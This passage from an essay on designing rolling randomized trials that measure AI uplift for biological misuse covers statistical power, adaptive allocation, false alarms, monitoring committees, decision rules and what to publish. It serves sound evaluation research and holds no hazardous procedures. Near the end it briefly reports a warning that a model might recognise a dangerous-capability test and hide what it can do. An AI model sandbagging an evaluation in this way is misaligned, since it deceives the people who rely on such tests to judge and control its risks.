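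For studies of fewer than 500 people, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends balancing the arms within groups of participants who have similar expertise and skill with AI, which matters most in small rounds.

Replacing pass or fail with a score can help much more. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and the top 10% of controls pass. A model that raises the pass rate to 20% has then raised the average score by 0.44 standard deviations. A round with 25 participants per arm has a 46% chance of detecting this by comparing average scores, but only a 26% chance by comparing pass rates. Each scored participant therefore provides as much information as 2.4 participants marked only as pass or fail.

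This assumes that AI improves scores throughout the range. In Active Site's cloning task, slightly fewer people finished with AI than without it, but a score that gave early steps heavy weight would still have favoured AI. The team should therefore check that a one-point gain means the same near the top of the scale as near the bottom.

Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and conclude from their laboratory pilot that uplift studies should not pursue statistical power or formal hypothesis tests. They want studies to describe in detail how AI changes people's work, and argue that regulators don't currently face a go/no-go decision that needs a single answer. Small rounds can supply such descriptions for every release. But Vaccaro and colleagues point out that Anthropic has pledged to identify whether its models "significantly help" people to deploy weapons of mass destruction. A developer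 with such a commitment needs to decide whether an effect is real.

These improvements make an intermediate design attractive. If the team runs three rounds with 50 participants per arm, uses scores instead of pass-or-fail results, and includes a baseline test whose correlation with those scores is 0.5, each round has about an 81% chance of detecting the 0.44-point shift. That is slightly better than the single pass-or-fail trial, and the design covers three models instead of one. However, it requires a scoring scheme that the team has already tested, and three of the six releases would get only automated tests. For experts, a crossover could reduce the number of participants needed even further.

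### Shifting participants between arms

In response-adaptive allocation, the team changes each participant's chance of being assigned to each arm as results come in. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020), a review of these methods, distinguishes rules meant to increase power from rules meant to give more patients the better treatment. Of these two goals, only power matters in an uplift trial.

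Adapting the allocation adds almost no power in a two-arm trial with these success rates. The most precise split of 300 people is about 171 with AI and 129 controls, because outcomes vary more in the group that succeeds more often. Compared with an equal split, this reduces the margin of error by only 1%, even if the team knows the true rates in advance.

Allocation rules meant to favour the better arm can instead put more people in the worse one, and can make a difference between arms harder to detect. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* cites simulations of one popular rule, Thompson sampling, which assigns people to arms according to the current probability that each is best. In a 200-person trial, it had up to a 43% chance of putting at least 20 more people in the worse arm than in the better one. *Response‐adaptive designs for binary responses* simulates a 150-person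 trial in which success rates are 30% and 70%. One adaptive rule detected the difference about 80% of the time, compared with 99% for equal allocation.

Adaptive allocation can find the best of many arms efficiently, but it may still need thousands of people. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design*, a guide for social scientists, simulates a trial with a control group and eight treatments. The success rate is 20% for the best treatment and 10% for the other arms. In the run it illustrates, the trial needed 2,300 people to identify the best arm, whom the team above would take nearly eight years to recruit. When the best arm's success rate was 12% instead of 20%, the trial needed 23,810 people.

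EGAP also ran the first scenario 1,000 times and found that the estimated effect averaged 11.9 points instead of 10. Most of the error came from the control group, whose estimated success rate averaged 8.3%. When controls happen to do badly early on, the rule assigns fewer people to that arm, which leaves less later data to correct the low estimate. In a misuse trial, this bias would exaggerate the danger.

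Drift in success rates during a trial adds another bias. Suppose AI makes no difference, but everyone's success rate rises from 10% in the first half to 16% in the second. If the team assigns equal groups in the first half and three people to AI for every control in the second, more of the AI arm's results come from the easier period. The AI arm then averages 13.6% and the control group 12.0%, a false uplift of 1.6 percentage points. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* reports that such trends can substantially increase false positives under standard analyses. *Robust Blocked Response-Adaptive Randomization Designs* (2019) proposes changing the ratio only between blocks of participants, so that each block provides a fair comparison. The analysis must then compare the arms within each block before combining the results.

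Granholm and colleagues conclude that fixed or tightly restricted allocation may be preferable in two-arm trials. An uplift team can get most of the benefit it wants by using automated tests before the round begins to decide which models to test and how many participants to assign to each. Unlike adaptive allocation, that choice doesn't depend on the participants' early results.

### False alarms across many models

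A team that tests every release will eventually raise a false alarm. If five harmless models each have a 5% chance of triggering one, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

With six models, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%. The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Each of the six tests would then need a P value below 0.0083, and the chance of at least one false alarm would return to about 5%. But a round of 25 per arm would detect a 10-point uplift only 8% of the time, compared with 26% without the correction.

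A strict threshold guards against false alarms, which can delay a developer's release and discredit the evaluators. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* defends its 0.005 threshold on the grounds that early studies set precedents in a young field where researchers have many ways to analyse their data. It would allow looser thresholds for direct replications. A new round would not qualify, even with the same protocol, because it tests a different model and a surprising result would still be a new claim. But at 0.005, even the single trial of 150 per arm would detect the 10-point uplift only 45% of the time.

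One argument against correction is that if a developer decides about each model separately, a false alarm about one doesn't make the decision about another any worse. Another is that correction would make the evidence needed to restrict a model depend on how many others came out that year. Vaccaro and colleagues add that strict corrections can hide real risks, and they recommend publishing both corrected and uncorrected P values.

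Misses accumulate across models too. If six models all give dangerous uplift and each trial has 80% power, the chance of missing at least one is 74%. Correcting only for false alarms raises that chance further.

The argument against correction is stronger when each test informs a separate decision. The team can instead publish how many false alarms it expects. Six tests a year at the 5% level would produce about one every three years if every model were harmless. The team should still correct when several tests inform one decision, for example if success on any of five tasks would lead it to restrict the same model. It also needs a correction before claiming that at least one of the year's models gave uplift, because that claim uses all six tests.

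### When a fixed trial is the better choice

The waits in the one-year comparison depend on testing only 25 people a month. If all 300 could take part in the first month, the single trial would have results after two months, as quickly as a small round. Splitting the participants into rounds would then cover more models but wouldn't produce any answer sooner. A fixed trial is therefore the natural choice when a team can run everyone at once.

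A single trial is also better when one model clearly matters most. Suppose one of the six models gives a 10-point uplift and the others give none. If the team picks a model at random for its single trial, it has a 13% chance of testing the dangerous one and detecting the uplift. Six small rounds have a 26% chance of detecting it. But if automated tests correctly identify the dangerous model, the single trial's chance rises to 79%. So the value of rolling rounds depends partly on how much the team trusts its automated tests.

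The size of the uplift that decision-makers need to detect or rule out can also determine the choice of design. If it is 10 points, rounds of 25 per arm are too small, even if earlier controls are pooled. A rare outcome strengthens the case for a fixed trial, because a small round may contain no successes.

Finally, a fixed trial is better when the decision is hard to reverse. Kim, Prieto‐Merino and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence‐Based Approaches to Quality Improvement*, recommend trading some rigour for speed when health services test simple, low-risk changes such as reminders. Temporarily tightening a filter on a hosted model is similar, so a small round may justify it. Publishing a model's weights is hard to reverse, so a developer considering it should wait for a trial large enough to rule out the uplift it fears.

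## Releasing results and acting on them between rounds

Unlike an ordinary trial, which usually reports once, after everyone has finished, a rolling trial produces results while some participants are still working. The developer may also be about to release the model being tested. The team therefore has to decide in advance who will see which results and how those people will act on them.

### Who sees the results during a round

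People who know which arm is ahead may change their behavior. FDA's E20 draft on adaptive trials warns that investigators might recruit different kinds of people or assess outcomes differently, and that no analysis can correct for this. Participants who hear of a small early effect may take it as proof of no effect and drop out.

An uplift trial has an additional problem, because the developer controls the model. If the developer learned early that the model looked dangerous, it could tighten a filter halfway through the round. If the model looked harmless, the developer could bring the release forward before the trial had enough data to support that decision.

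Medical trials deal with this by appointing an independent data monitoring committee, a small group that sees each arm's results and recommends whether to continue the trial. Under the E20 draft, its members should generally have no conflicts of interest, no part in running the trial and no job with the organisation responsible for it. An uplift trial could divide access to results as follows.

| Who | During the round | After the last session |
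|---|---|---|
| Participants | Their own arm | A summary of the results |
| Graders and investigators | Total successes across all arms | Results by arm, once the analysis code is final |
| Monitoring committee and its statistician | Results by arm at the planned looks | Everything |
| Developer | Technical faults, and a warning if the results cross an alarm boundary | Its own model's result, a few days before publication |
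| Funders | Recruitment and spending | Results when the public gets them |

A medical trial's committee mainly protects the patients in the trial, but in a misuse trial most of the people at risk are not participants. The committee therefore needs the authority to warn the developer before the round ends. It can tell the developer which model crossed the boundary without giving the estimate.

A developer can also learn something when no result is announced. In the earlier example with up to 192 people per arm, it could infer from silence after the first look that the AI arm was less than 15.4 points ahead, which is too vague to do much harm. The E20 draft also lets investigators keep the exact rule in a confidential appendix to the committee's charter, and an uplift team could publish that appendix after the round.

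A shared control group makes early publication harder. If one model's arm finishes first, publishing its result reveals how the controls are doing, which is half of the comparison for every model still in the trial. Unless a model triggers a warning, the team should hold all results until the round ends.

### Active Site's advisory board

Active Site planned no interim analysis, so it needed a monitoring committee less. It did have an advisory board of ten experts in biosecurity, virology and national security. According to Hong and colleagues, the board advised on the design, considered whether publishing could do harm, and authorised publication. Two of the trial's three funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the board. The funders gave advice but had no authority over the trial's design or how the team ran it.

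The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the companies whose models the trial tested. Staff from all three also helped design and run the trial.

The funders had no obvious way to influence the measurements, because the only staff who knew the assignments were two couriers with no part in the design, grading or analysis. Publication is the weak point, because a board that can authorise a paper can presumably also block it. Nothing suggests that the funders tried to suppress anything, but the main result was one that AI companies would welcome, so the arrangement has not yet been tested with an unwelcome result.

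In a rolling trial, this conflict would recur every round. Funders could help with the core protocol before the first round, then leave publication decisions to board members with no financial link to the developers. Those members could remove hazardous details but should not be able to withhold the main estimate beyond a fixed deadline.

### Writing the decision before the data

According to its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic would consider the result of its virology trial notable if people using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18. They averaged 4.3, well above that threshold.

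Anyone can check a rule like this, but it uses an average even though a single critical failure would ruin the procedure. If each of the 18 failures independently had a 10% chance of occurring, participants would average 1.8 failures, and about 15% of them would make none (0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.15). A group could therefore narrowly miss the benchmark while about one person in seven had a complete protocol. The number of complete protocols, which was zero in this trial, would be a closer measure of the danger.

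The rule also doesn't account for chance. If individual results had a standard deviation of 1.5 failures, a model with a true average of 1.4 would still miss the benchmark about 18% of the time in a trial with 12 participants. And because the rule doesn't use the control group, it measures how good the protocols are, not how much the model helped.

Another benchmark in the card is for expert red teaming, in which specialists probe the model and grade its usefulness to an attacker from 0 to 4. Anthropic treats a median grade of 2 as a meaningful sign that the model can help people with basic training make known weapons. The median was 2, but Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed that threshold. It applied real-time filters, as it had to earlier models with similar abilities, so reaching the benchmark changed little.

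Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy required a yes-or-no decision about which level of safeguards each model needed. The February 2026 version still has capability thresholds but puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk. This is reasonable, since one trial is only part of the evidence, but a company that wants to release a model can too easily adjust its judgement after seeing the result. A written rule could set the default, and the developer could publish its reasons for any departure. The E20 draft similarly allows deviations from some rules if the plan describes in advance what might justify them.

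The following rule is for Marlow 3, the invented model in the specimen appendix. Suppose decision-makers judge that an uplift of 0.5 standard deviations in planning scores would matter. With 55 people using the model, 77 controls and a single analysis at the end, the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus about 0.35 standard deviations.

| Estimated uplift (standard deviations) | Action | Chance if true uplift is 0 | Chance if true uplift is 0.5 | Chance if true uplift is 1.0 |
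|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15: rules out 0.5 | No change | 81% | 2.5% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.15 to 0.35: rules out neither 0 nor 0.5 | Keep current safeguards; run a further round | 17% | 17% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.35 to 0.85: rules out 0 but not 0.5 | Add temporary safeguards within a week; run a larger round | 2.5% | 78% | 19% |
| Above 0.85: rules out 0.5 and anything smaller | Add lasting safeguards within a week | Under 0.1% | 2.5% | 81% |

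A one-week deadline is realistic only if the safeguards already exist. In his post for METR, Righetti says that recent filters for chemical and biological content probably took teams of engineers months to develop. He distinguishes between when a developer should start building safeguards and when they must work reliably. Using them early also gives the developer time to reduce mistaken refusals of legitimate scientific questions. For Marlow 3, even an inconclusive result would be a good reason to start building.

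### What experts expected, and what they feared

Someone still has to decide how much uplift matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's study of the Active Site trial is one of the few attempts to link novices' success in a laboratory to the chance of a disaster. For the study, Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

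| Group | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The samples were small and the differences were not statistically significant, but knowing virology evidently didn't help people predict how novices would do. A team that asks only specialists to set its margin may get a poor one.

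The respondents also estimated the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. In a follow-up survey, they gave estimates for different hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of novices succeeded, 0.7% if 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and 1.3% if half succeeded.

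Each extra percentage point of success therefore corresponded to roughly 0.02 points of outbreak risk. At that rate, an uplift of ten points corresponds to an extra 0.2 points of risk in a year, or 200 expected deaths if every such outbreak killed 100,000 people.

This is only a rough guide to setting a margin. Forecasters who hear that AI helps novices may also conclude that it helps experts, so the extra risk they forecast may not all come from novices. Their initial estimates also varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 0.005% to 1%.

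Sixty-five of the 77 answered the follow-up survey, three months after the first. After learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ranged only from 6% to 7.5%.

That agreement looks too close, given that four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 13%, and a 2026 trial would test better models. The forecasters had seen one another's predictions, which may have made their forecasts more similar. A rolling trial could collect independent forecasts before each round. A result far outside the range of those forecasts would be a reason to check the trial for errors and run the next round sooner.

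### Covering the models released between rounds

A finding of uplift stays useful for longer than a finding of no uplift. As a reader commented below SecureBio's essay on biological risk evidence, if one model gives uplift, its more capable successor presumably does too, and the remaining question is whether the safeguards work. A finding of no uplift provides little evidence about the successor.

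SecureBio's essay proposes covering the gap with "correlates of uplift". The name comes from vaccine research, where scientists use easily measured immune responses to estimate how well a vaccine protects people. For AI, researchers would go through these steps:

1. Record how participants use the model during a trial.
2. Find the points where its advice rescued them or let them fail.
3. Match each point to a benchmark question that tests the same ability, or write one if none exists.
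4. Check whether models that differ in measured uplift differ in the same way on those questions.
5. Run the questions on each new model before its release.

This is more specific than the regression Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, because it starts from particular failures instead of overall scores. SecureBio expects the resulting tests to cost about a tenth as much as a trial. Another reader commented that the method needs many assumptions. Even if a newer model would have given better advice, researchers have to guess whether the participant would have followed it and succeeded.

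The benchmark also has to match what people do in the trial. On a long virology exercise, Zhang and colleagues found that people with AI scored higher than the average AI model working alone. But the instructions for people left out a section that accounted for three of the ten criteria used to mark the models, and two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts. A correlation based on those scores could reflect the marking and the refusals more than the models' abilities.

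A benchmark near its maximum can't track uplift either. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, scores on Anthropic's two automated virology tasks rose only from 0.79 to 0.81 and from 0.91 to 0.94, while critical failures in the human trial fell by about a third. The human comparison was small, so part of the drop in critical failures may be due to chance.

In a rolling trial, the team could test the proposal by using the benchmark to predict each new model's uplift, with an interval, and registering the prediction before the round starts. They would later check whether the measured uplift fell inside the interval. The prediction should also be more accurate than assuming the new model gives the same uplift as the last one.

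Proving the link between benchmark scores and uplift would take years. With six models, even a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from about zero to 0.98. With 12 models, the interval is 0.42 to 0.94. The team could learn faster by predicting which steps of the task the model will help with, because one trial can test many of these predictions. Active Site, for example, monitored 22 steps in a single trial. However, results for different steps are not independent, because someone who fails an early step never reaches the later ones.

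The most serious objection is that the link between benchmark scores and usefulness may fail for a new kind of model. Benchmarks based on text conversations may be a poor guide to a system that watches the user's hands on video or controls laboratory equipment. SecureBio acknowledges that usefulness can jump while scores rise smoothly, as happened when coding agents became good enough for everyday work. It also warns that developers could deliberately lower a model's score on a dangerous-capability test, and that a model might recognise the test and hide what it can do.

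A benchmark should therefore cover a new model only when the model's scores fall within the range of models already tested with people, the model has no important new tools, and the upper end of its predicted uplift is below the margin. Any other model would get the strictest safeguards in use until the next round.

### When late evidence is too late

Under all these arrangements, some trial results will arrive after release. Righetti considers this tolerable only if the developer can still reverse the release.

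Tightening the filters on a hosted model limits the harm from then on, but it can't take back advice the model has already given. If the developer has published the weights, the extra risk continues until the model no longer adds anything to what attackers can get elsewhere.

A developer planning to publish weights should therefore test the model as an attacker would have it, with filters off and trained refusals removed. It could offer the model through its own service during the round and publish the weights only if the trial ruled out the uplift that matters. If the result were inconclusive, the developer would wait to publish the weights but might keep the hosted model available under its existing safeguards.

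This would delay the benefits of open models by months, and developers may object that a competitor will publish first. But a trial completed after release would be a poor substitute because it couldn't change the release it tested, though it could inform the next one and help governments prepare.

A developer cannot always reverse the release of a hosted model either. If someone steals the weights, the developer is in the same position as if it had published them. The developer's security therefore affects how long it can safely wait for evidence.

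### More experts and more automated tests

Real decisions still rest on thin evidence. Outside reviewers of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model was unlikely to enable expert-backed teams to make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19, but objected that this conclusion depended too heavily on slow, subjective judgements by a few people. Some of the evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons.

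Panels that small can make a decision rule almost useless. In its April card, Anthropic said it would count it as a meaningful sign of this higher capability if at least a third of the red-teaming experts, and no fewer than three, gave the model the top grade for uplift. A panel of three would have to be unanimous. If each expert independently had a 40% chance of giving that grade, a panel of three would meet the benchmark about 6% of the time, and a panel of 12 about 77%.

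The reviewers asked for more experts. They also asked for new automated tests, because human evaluations may become too slow as models improve. They said Anthropic had not introduced an automated test for this threshold since May. They suspected that one existing test, on designing RNA sequences, understated the model's ability, and estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources.

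The two requests complement each other. Experts could take part in scheduled rounds large enough to give a clear answer, and automated tests could cover the releases in between. Each round would also show whether those tests were still predictive. The reviewers also wanted independent groups to assess the chemical and biological evidence, as they had for other risks. A monitoring committee could do part of this, since it would already have seen the unpublished data.

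### What to publish and what to withhold

Within days of the final analysis, a team could release the main estimate, its interval and the action the rule requires, then publish the full paper months later. If the uplift is large, even the short version might attract attackers to the model, so the developer could have up to 30 days to strengthen its safeguards before the team releases anything.

Two existing standards cover most of what the full report needs. The first extends CONSORT, the usual checklist for reporting randomised trials. *The adaptive designs CONSORT extension (ACE) statement* (Dimairo, Pallmann and colleagues, 2020) added seven items for adaptive trials and modified nine others. It cites a review in which 15 of 35 submissions to regulators needed clarification because they hadn't explained how the trial would recalculate its sample size. The second, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, has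 28 criteria for reporting AI tests. It is designed for benchmarks and has only preliminary guidance on uplift trials, so a team running one has to adapt it.

The standards differ on where the information should appear. Dimairo and colleagues accept links to a public protocol or appendix, while STREAM gives credit only for information in the developer's own report on the model. A rolling trial could satisfy both by publishing the full core protocol once and including a completed checklist in every report.

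STREAM lets developers leave hazardous details out of a report if they give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body. For an uplift trial, these details would include laboratory instructions, successful answers and conversations with the model. The team should always publish the number of people in each arm, the main result and what the developer did about it.

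| What to report | Based on | What the team may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Type of adaptive design and the planned changes | CONSORT extension | Nothing |
| Unplanned changes, with reasons | CONSORT extension | Hazardous task details |
| Decision rules, whether they were binding, and the planned and actual dates of each look | CONSORT extension | Exact boundaries, until the round ends |
| Who could see interim results, and how the team kept them confidential | CONSORT extension | Names of people at risk of harassment |
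| Interim results and the decisions that followed | CONSORT extension | Everything except warnings, until the round ends |
| How participants differed between stages or rounds | CONSORT extension | Anything that could identify a participant |
| Statistical methods, the full analysis plan and the funders' role | CONSORT extension | Nothing |
| The threat, the results that would raise or lower concern, and whether the team set them beforehand | STREAM | Details that would help an attacker |
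| Exact model version, active safeguards and tools | STREAM | Ways around the safeguards |
| A sample task and answer, and how typical they are | STREAM | Hazardous passages, marked as removed |
| Who graded the work, how, and how closely they agreed | STREAM | Graders' names and hazardous marking criteria |
| Time allowed for interpreting the results before release, and any notable disagreements | STREAM | Hazardous technical details |
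| What evidence would overturn the conclusion, and predictions for future models | STREAM | Details that would help an attacker |
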